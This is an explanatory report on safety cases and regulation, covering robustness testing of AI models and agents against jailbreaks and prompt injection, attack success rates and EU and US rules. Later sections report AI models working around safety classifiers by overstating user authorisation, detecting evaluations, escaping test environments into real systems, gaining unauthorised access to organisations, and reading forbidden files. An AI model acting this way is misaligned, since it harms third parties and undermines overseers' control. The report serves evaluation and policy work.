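People who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Experienced companies had prepared its safety case, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. In his official review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found the safety case full of errors. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was already safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork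 exercise. An AI provider could make the same mistake with a product that has sold well for years. The assessor should therefore look for evidence against the safety claim, and should have the time and access to find it.

### How the approaches compare

| | Medical devices (US) | Aircraft (EU) | Driver assistance (US) | Automated driving (UN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | The maker states the intended use and patients | EASA's guidance asks for ranges of all relevant parameters | The maker chooses it | The maker declares it and an authority assesses it |
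| Check before use | The FDA reads the maker's tests | EASA examines the evidence and certifies the design | The maker certifies its own vehicle | An authority audits the maker and tests the vehicle |
| Updates | A change control plan, or a new application for significant changes | Significant design changes need new approval | The maker can release them without asking first | The maker needs an approved process for updates |
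| Failures | Makers report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Makers and operators report safety incidents | Makers report certain crashes | Makers report on safety in use |

Independent testing is the weakest point almost everywhere. Under the UN rules alone, someone other than the maker routinely tests the product, but a few days on a track can cover only a small part of the operating domain. The FDA and EASA can reject poor evidence, but a reviewer who reads a company's results can't easily tell what the company never measured.

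Checks before sale may not always be better than checks afterwards. The FDA's reviewers let through many devices without a reported test at a second hospital, while NHTSA found a specific weakness in software it had never approved, though it did so because people crashed. A sensible regulator would ask Tesla for glare tests before sale and crash reports afterwards. The American system has only the crash reports, since no federal standard requires a test of how well driver-assistance software works in glare.

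### What hiring and credit could borrow

The declared operating domain would transfer well to software that ranks job applicants. A provider could state which jobs, countries, languages and types of CV the software is fit for, and count the training CVs for each combination. If it had 40,000 CVs from office workers and 12 from people who had retrained as nurses after the age of 40, a hospital would know not to use it for hiring nurses. These categories would be cruder than an aircraft's, because no physical law limits what people write in a CV. Another difference from aircraft is that applicants learn which CVs the software ranks highly and change theirs to match.

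Change control plans might be even more useful for lenders, since they retrain their models often. A lender's plan could specify the data, tests and limits for every future version, including how far the approval rate may fall for any group of customers. The lender would still assess itself under the AI Act, but an authority could later check the file to see whether the lender had followed its own rules.

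In aviation, EASA suggests that a tool may not need its own approval if people fully and independently verify its output. Hiring software that ranks 1,000 applicants for a recruiter who reads only the top 50 would not meet that condition, because nobody has verified the other 950 results. By EASA's reasoning, the software would need full evidence of its own, even though the recruiter makes the final decision, as providers often stress.

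Failure reporting is much harder to copy. Everyone involved in a crash knows that it happened, and investigators can often reconstruct it. Four reported crashes were enough for NHTSA to open a case against Tesla. A good applicant whom hiring software wrongly ranks 600th gets a rejection, doesn't know that anything went wrong, and would almost certainly never find the few others who were wrongly rejected. The employer doesn't know about the error either, because it never sees how the person would have done the job.

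Employers and lenders therefore have to produce the missing evidence on purpose. A lender could approve a random sample of 400 applicants whom its model had narrowly rejected. If the model predicted that 15% would default and only 8% did, the lender has been turning away good customers. With 32 defaults at a loss of €2,000 each, the experiment would cost about €64,000 before interest. The lender would learn little about people far below the cut-off, and lending to them just to find out could leave some with debts they can't repay.

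Auditors can run some robustness tests without knowing outcomes, such as which applicants would have been good at a job. An auditor could submit 1,000 CVs to hiring software, each in two layouts with identical content. If the software invites 80 of the applicants in one layout but rejects them in the other, its decisions depend on something irrelevant for 8% of applicants, and at least one of the two decisions about each of them must be wrong. Passing the test wouldn't show that the software picks the right people, since it could reject the best applicant in both layouts.

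## Can general-purpose models and AI agents be tested for robustness?

Testers can measure how often a particular attacker defeats a general-purpose model or an AI agent, but they can't list the inputs for which such a system ought to work. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is one that its developer didn't train for a single task. An agent is a system in which a model acts through tools, for example by browsing the web, sending email or running code. Developers and outside evaluators published many test results for both in 2026. Some look excellent, but the figures need careful reading, because attacks on one product succeeded 1% of the time in one test and 57% in another.

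### Any text, and the power to act

Suppose the hospital with the X-ray classifier also uses an agent to handle the radiology department's email. The agent reads messages, looks up patients' records, books X-rays and replies.

The X-ray company could declare its classifier fit for frontal X-rays of adults and have the software reject most other images. The hospital can declare the agent fit for emails about appointments, but patients will also ask about their results, and some will write in Polish. Any operating domain the hospital declares will be much narrower than the range of emails it receives.

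There is also no single correct output. An X-ray either shows pneumonia or it doesn't, but many replies to a patient would be fine, so a person or another model has to grade them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, shows how hard grading can be. A tester asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places, and the model wrote the scene but left out the script of the call. Another repeatedly asked for a list of invented supporters, and the model kept refusing but described how somebody could make one. Graders could reasonably disagree about whether that refusal counts as a success.

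Text also has no natural limit on how far an input may vary. Researchers who attack image classifiers can limit the change in each pixel value to 8/255. Someone who emails the hospital chooses every word, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{800}$ possible emails of 200 words. Most are gibberish, but nobody can say which of the others are "close" to an ordinary email. Even deleting the word "not" can reverse what an email asks for.

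Mistakes do more harm when a model can use tools, because a wrong answer can lead to a cancelled appointment or a deleted file. Agents also work in many steps. If a task takes 50 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of error, the agent will finish without an error only about 61% of the time.

Two kinds of attack get most of the attention. A jailbreak is a request phrased to defeat a model's safeguards, so the attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the user is usually the victim. For example, an email to the radiology department could contain hidden instructions for the agent to forward the last month's messages to a stranger. Anthropic points out that any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed to prompt injection.

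### Refusals and persistence

Testers measure resistance to jailbreaks by sending harmful requests and counting how often the model gives in. Models usually give in much more often when a user keeps trying than when the user asks once. Mythos 5.1 responded acceptably to 99.67% of 300 harmful requests about elections sent as single messages. In conversations where the user kept pushing, it did so 90% of the time, give or take 5 points. VentureBeat reports that the jailbreak rate for OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns.

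A model's refusal rate for malicious requests needs to be read alongside how often it helps with legitimate ones, just as a test's sensitivity needs to be read alongside its specificity. As a coding agent, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of legitimate or borderline ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports that the model helped with legitimate security work more often than any other in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often. Neither test included the additional safeguards in Anthropic's products.

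Severity also matters, because a jailbreak that helps somebody make a weapon should count for more than one that produces an insulting poem. Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for either model, but this is reassuring only to the extent that capable people looked for one.

### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

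$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. Even a rate this low can therefore be a serious weakness in an inbox that accepts email from anyone.

Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are much easier to hijack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that older model's rates as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for 100. At the extreme, an average of 1% could mean that one task in 100 is always hijacked and the others never are, in which case 100 attempts would still succeed in only 1% of tasks. An average of 1% per attempt is therefore compatible with anything from 1% to 63% over 100 attempts, and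 an attacker who learns from each failure might exceed that range. Buyers should ask for the measured rate at the number of attempts they expect.

The security firm Gray Swan runs a prompt injection benchmark with British and American government institutes and several developers. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and uses 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions and that worked on several models. Anthropic published results from the benchmark in September 2026.

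| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Models have improved a great deal since Opus 4.5, although the benchmarks differ too much for an exact comparison. Even at a rate of 0.1%, an attacker who sent one email to 1,000 inboxes would hijack one agent on average. If the agents were identical, the email might well hijack many of them or none.

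The hospital could set an acceptance criterion for its own agent, such as giving an attacker who sends 100 emails at most a 1% chance of obtaining a patient's data. If the attempts were independent, each email could have at most a 0.01% chance of success. Confirming that would take about 30,000 attempts without a success, by the same calculation as for tests without a failure. Software can run that many, but the result would apply only to the kind of attacker in the test.

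### Attackers who adapt

Known attacks are a weak test of text-based defences, just as they were for image classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. When the team tailored attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

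Anthropic cites that work as a reason not to rely on fixed lists of attacks, and its own figures support this. Gray Swan also built automated attackers that refine their attacks through practice, and ran them on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. The second attacker trained longer than the first and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when each model could reason before answering. The last column gives the results with an added filter that checks incoming material for hidden instructions.

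| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the first attacker, but it was the worst of the four against the stronger one. A buyer who used the first result to choose between these products would have chosen badly if real attackers resembled the stronger one. The stronger attacker got through to Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, even with the filter.

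The results for Fable 5.1 also illustrate the difference between testing a model and testing a system. When a safety classifier flags a request as possible hacking, Anthropic's product passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the product passed about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8, and the attacker hijacked that model almost nine times in ten. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The product failed more than half the time, but a test of Fable 5.1 alone might have reported a failure rate near zero.

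The zero doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the requests the classifier removed, which were the ones that looked most like hacking. Gray Swan also trained the first attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on Fable 5.1, so an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

Results differ just as much between the settings in which an agent works. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it operated a computer through the screen, with an attack success rate of 4.1% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding. For the older Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a screen, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. A single average across settings would understate the risk for a hospital whose agent clicks through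 a booking system.

Comparing developers is harder still, because they have no common way to measure robustness. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared four developers' disclosures. Anthropic reported that attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in a browser in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on its links to other services. Google published no figure, and Meta published one only for its protective software. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures aren't comparable, because the two developers tested different things against different attackers. OpenAI's score converts to a failure rate of 3.7%, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is safer than Opus 4.8. OpenAI has since published results for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks succeeded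 about 0.05% of the time when they came directly through chat and 3.77% when they came through tools and outside content.

### Rules that require tests and rules that require disclosure

Article 15 of the AI Act would apply to hiring software built on a general-purpose model, but not to the model itself. Developers of the most capable models have separate duties under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". This means a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

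Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and to document the results. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and other security breaches. The article doesn't mention robustness, and its adversarial tests are meant to find systemic risks.

Neither Article 15 nor Article 55 obliges anyone to find out how often the hospital's email agent can be hijacked. An agent that only books appointments probably isn't high-risk, so Article 15 wouldn't apply. A prompt injection that leaked 300 patients' records would be serious for the patients but hardly a systemic risk. Data-protection law requires the hospital to secure the records and test its security regularly, but it doesn't mention prompt injection.

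Developers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 55. The Code is voluntary and more specific than the Act. Signatories set criteria for acceptable risk before they evaluate a model, and bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. They must also decide who is responsible for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four jobs they must allocate: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

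As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Developers therefore cannot gain a presumption of compliance by following such a standard, and inspectors have no agreed test to use.

The American state laws mostly require disclosure. California and New York require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. California defines these roughly as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Illinois has a similar law and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state to also require independent audits.

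| Rule | In force | Does it require tests? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, including adversarial tests | The Commission can demand information and evaluate the model itself |
| EU Code of Practice | Since 2025, for companies that sign | Yes, in more detail | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | It prescribes none; developers must follow their published framework | None required; developers disclose the role of any outside evaluators |
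| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | It prescribes none; developers publish a safety framework | No annual audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Mainly a disclosure law | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

California also requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York within 72 hours. Disclosure can still lead to tests, because a developer has to carry out any tests it promises in its framework. But that means these laws may give developers a reason to promise little. The Illinois audits won't necessarily solve this, because an auditor could confirm that a company followed all its procedures without ever trying to break the model.

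The European duties look stricter, but how much they constrain developers depends on whether anyone checks the developers' answers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, including how they have changed their risk assessments. He also summarises an open letter from civil-society groups, researchers and two Members of the European Parliament, who object that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims such as evaluation results.

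Published criteria would make verification easier. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts most of Anthropic's decisions about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, but complains that the company gathers data and then judges by feel. He asks what higher number in its biology tests would have changed the outcome. The same question applies to prompt injection. Anthropic publishes a figure of 12.80% for Fable 5.1 with its filter, but readers can't tell whether 20% would have delayed the release.

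### Test results and conduct in use

Test results can be too pessimistic. Anthropic considers the stronger Gray Swan attacker unrealistically powerful, because it practised on the exact scenarios in the test and had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker normally doesn't know how a hospital has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is fair for a hospital with unusual software but weaker for a mass-market product, which an attacker can subscribe to and practise on in private.

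They can also be too optimistic. In 110 browser environments with ten attempts each, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards. The 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.3% if all 1,100 attempts were independent, but 2.7% if only the 110 environments were independent of each other. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test, which the testers had first developed against an older model.

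The result may not apply to the buyer's version of the product either. The 0.5% for Opus 4.8 was for Anthropic's own browser products. VentureBeat notes that companies building on the model through its programming interface don't get those products' safeguards. If the hospital's supplier built its product that way, 31.5% would be a better starting estimate, though the supplier's own instructions and permissions could raise or lower it.

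A model's score can change even when the model doesn't. The Decoder reported that 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September figure was 4.8%. Between the two, the reported results had expanded by nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and testers had started running the model with its classifiers and fallback switched on. The increase of 2.8 percentage points is larger than the first figure itself, so small differences between products deserve little weight.

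Rare behaviour is the hardest to predict. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic saw the model work around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At that rate, a test of 1,000 outputs would have less than a 10% chance of including even one case, while a million outputs in ordinary use could contain up to 100.

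Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than they would in use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic has published little about how large this difference is.

### Test environments that reached real systems

Testing an agent that has real tools can cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

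That disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from or through a third party's test environment and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth. The models' instructions had described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

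OpenAI's models forced their way out of an environment that was meant to be closed, while Anthropic's went through an opening the testers didn't know about. An assessor has to look for both kinds of failure. An unnoticed opening also makes the result harder to interpret. If a model attacks a company after its instructions say the company is fictional, the test hasn't cleanly measured whether it would attack a real one.

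At least one misconfiguration becomes likely when developers run many tests. If each environment has a 0.1% chance of being accidentally connected to the internet, the chance that at least one of 1,000 environments is connected is about 63%. Before each run, testers could try to reach an outside address from inside the environment, and stop if they succeed. They should also remove real passwords and monitor connections during the run. Anthropic found its three cases only when it reviewed old records, after the real organisations had been attacked.

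Less dramatic errors can also make the evidence unreliable. Gray Swan discovered that some Claude models had reasoned before answering in runs it had labelled "without thinking", because a default setting had changed. As a result, earlier system cards contained incorrect figures.

### Outside tests before release

The best argument for outside testing is that outsiders find things that developers miss. An outside partner noticed that Fable 5.1 had used a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, and then found that the earlier Fable 5 had done the same. The incident was minor, but Anthropic acknowledges that its internal alignment tests had caught neither this nor the cybersecurity incidents. Developers also have a commercial interest in good results, and for now they mostly choose which results to publish. Some already invite outside testers. Anthropic's *Introducing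 Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that METR and Frontier Design tested that model before its release.

Outside testers help most when they work differently from the developer. Suppose a developer's own tests find 70% of serious flaws and an outside team's tests find 50%. If the two sets of tests are independent, together they miss 15% of the flaws, compared with 30% for the developer's tests alone. An outside team that runs the same benchmark as the developer may find nothing new.

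The case against is that a favourable report can make people trust a system more than the evidence allows. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an automated attacker sees an agent's replies and changes its approach. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. An evaluator who stopped there could honestly report an almost perfect result. The hospital might then let the agent open every patient's record, which would make a successful attack far more damaging. Outside testing can also add risks, since Anthropic's three incidents involved third parties' environments.

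These objections are good reasons not to treat a test as a guarantee of robustness, but they do little to undermine the case for requiring tests. A successful attack is solid evidence of a weakness even if the test covered only a tiny part of what the system can do. Regulators could therefore require developers to give outside testers access to the complete product, time to adapt their attacks, and freedom to publish their findings. Regulators could use the results to delay a release or restrict an agent's tools. A good result should not excuse a developer from monitoring the product afterwards.

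For many agents, it may be easier to limit what a successful attack can do. The hospital could let its agent open only the record of the patient who wrote, and require staff to approve every message to a new address. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce both rules, whatever text the model receives, and testers can check that software against a fixed list of permissions. Approvals would take staff time, and staff might start to click "approve" without reading, but a hidden instruction to forward a month of messages would have to get past a person as well as the model.
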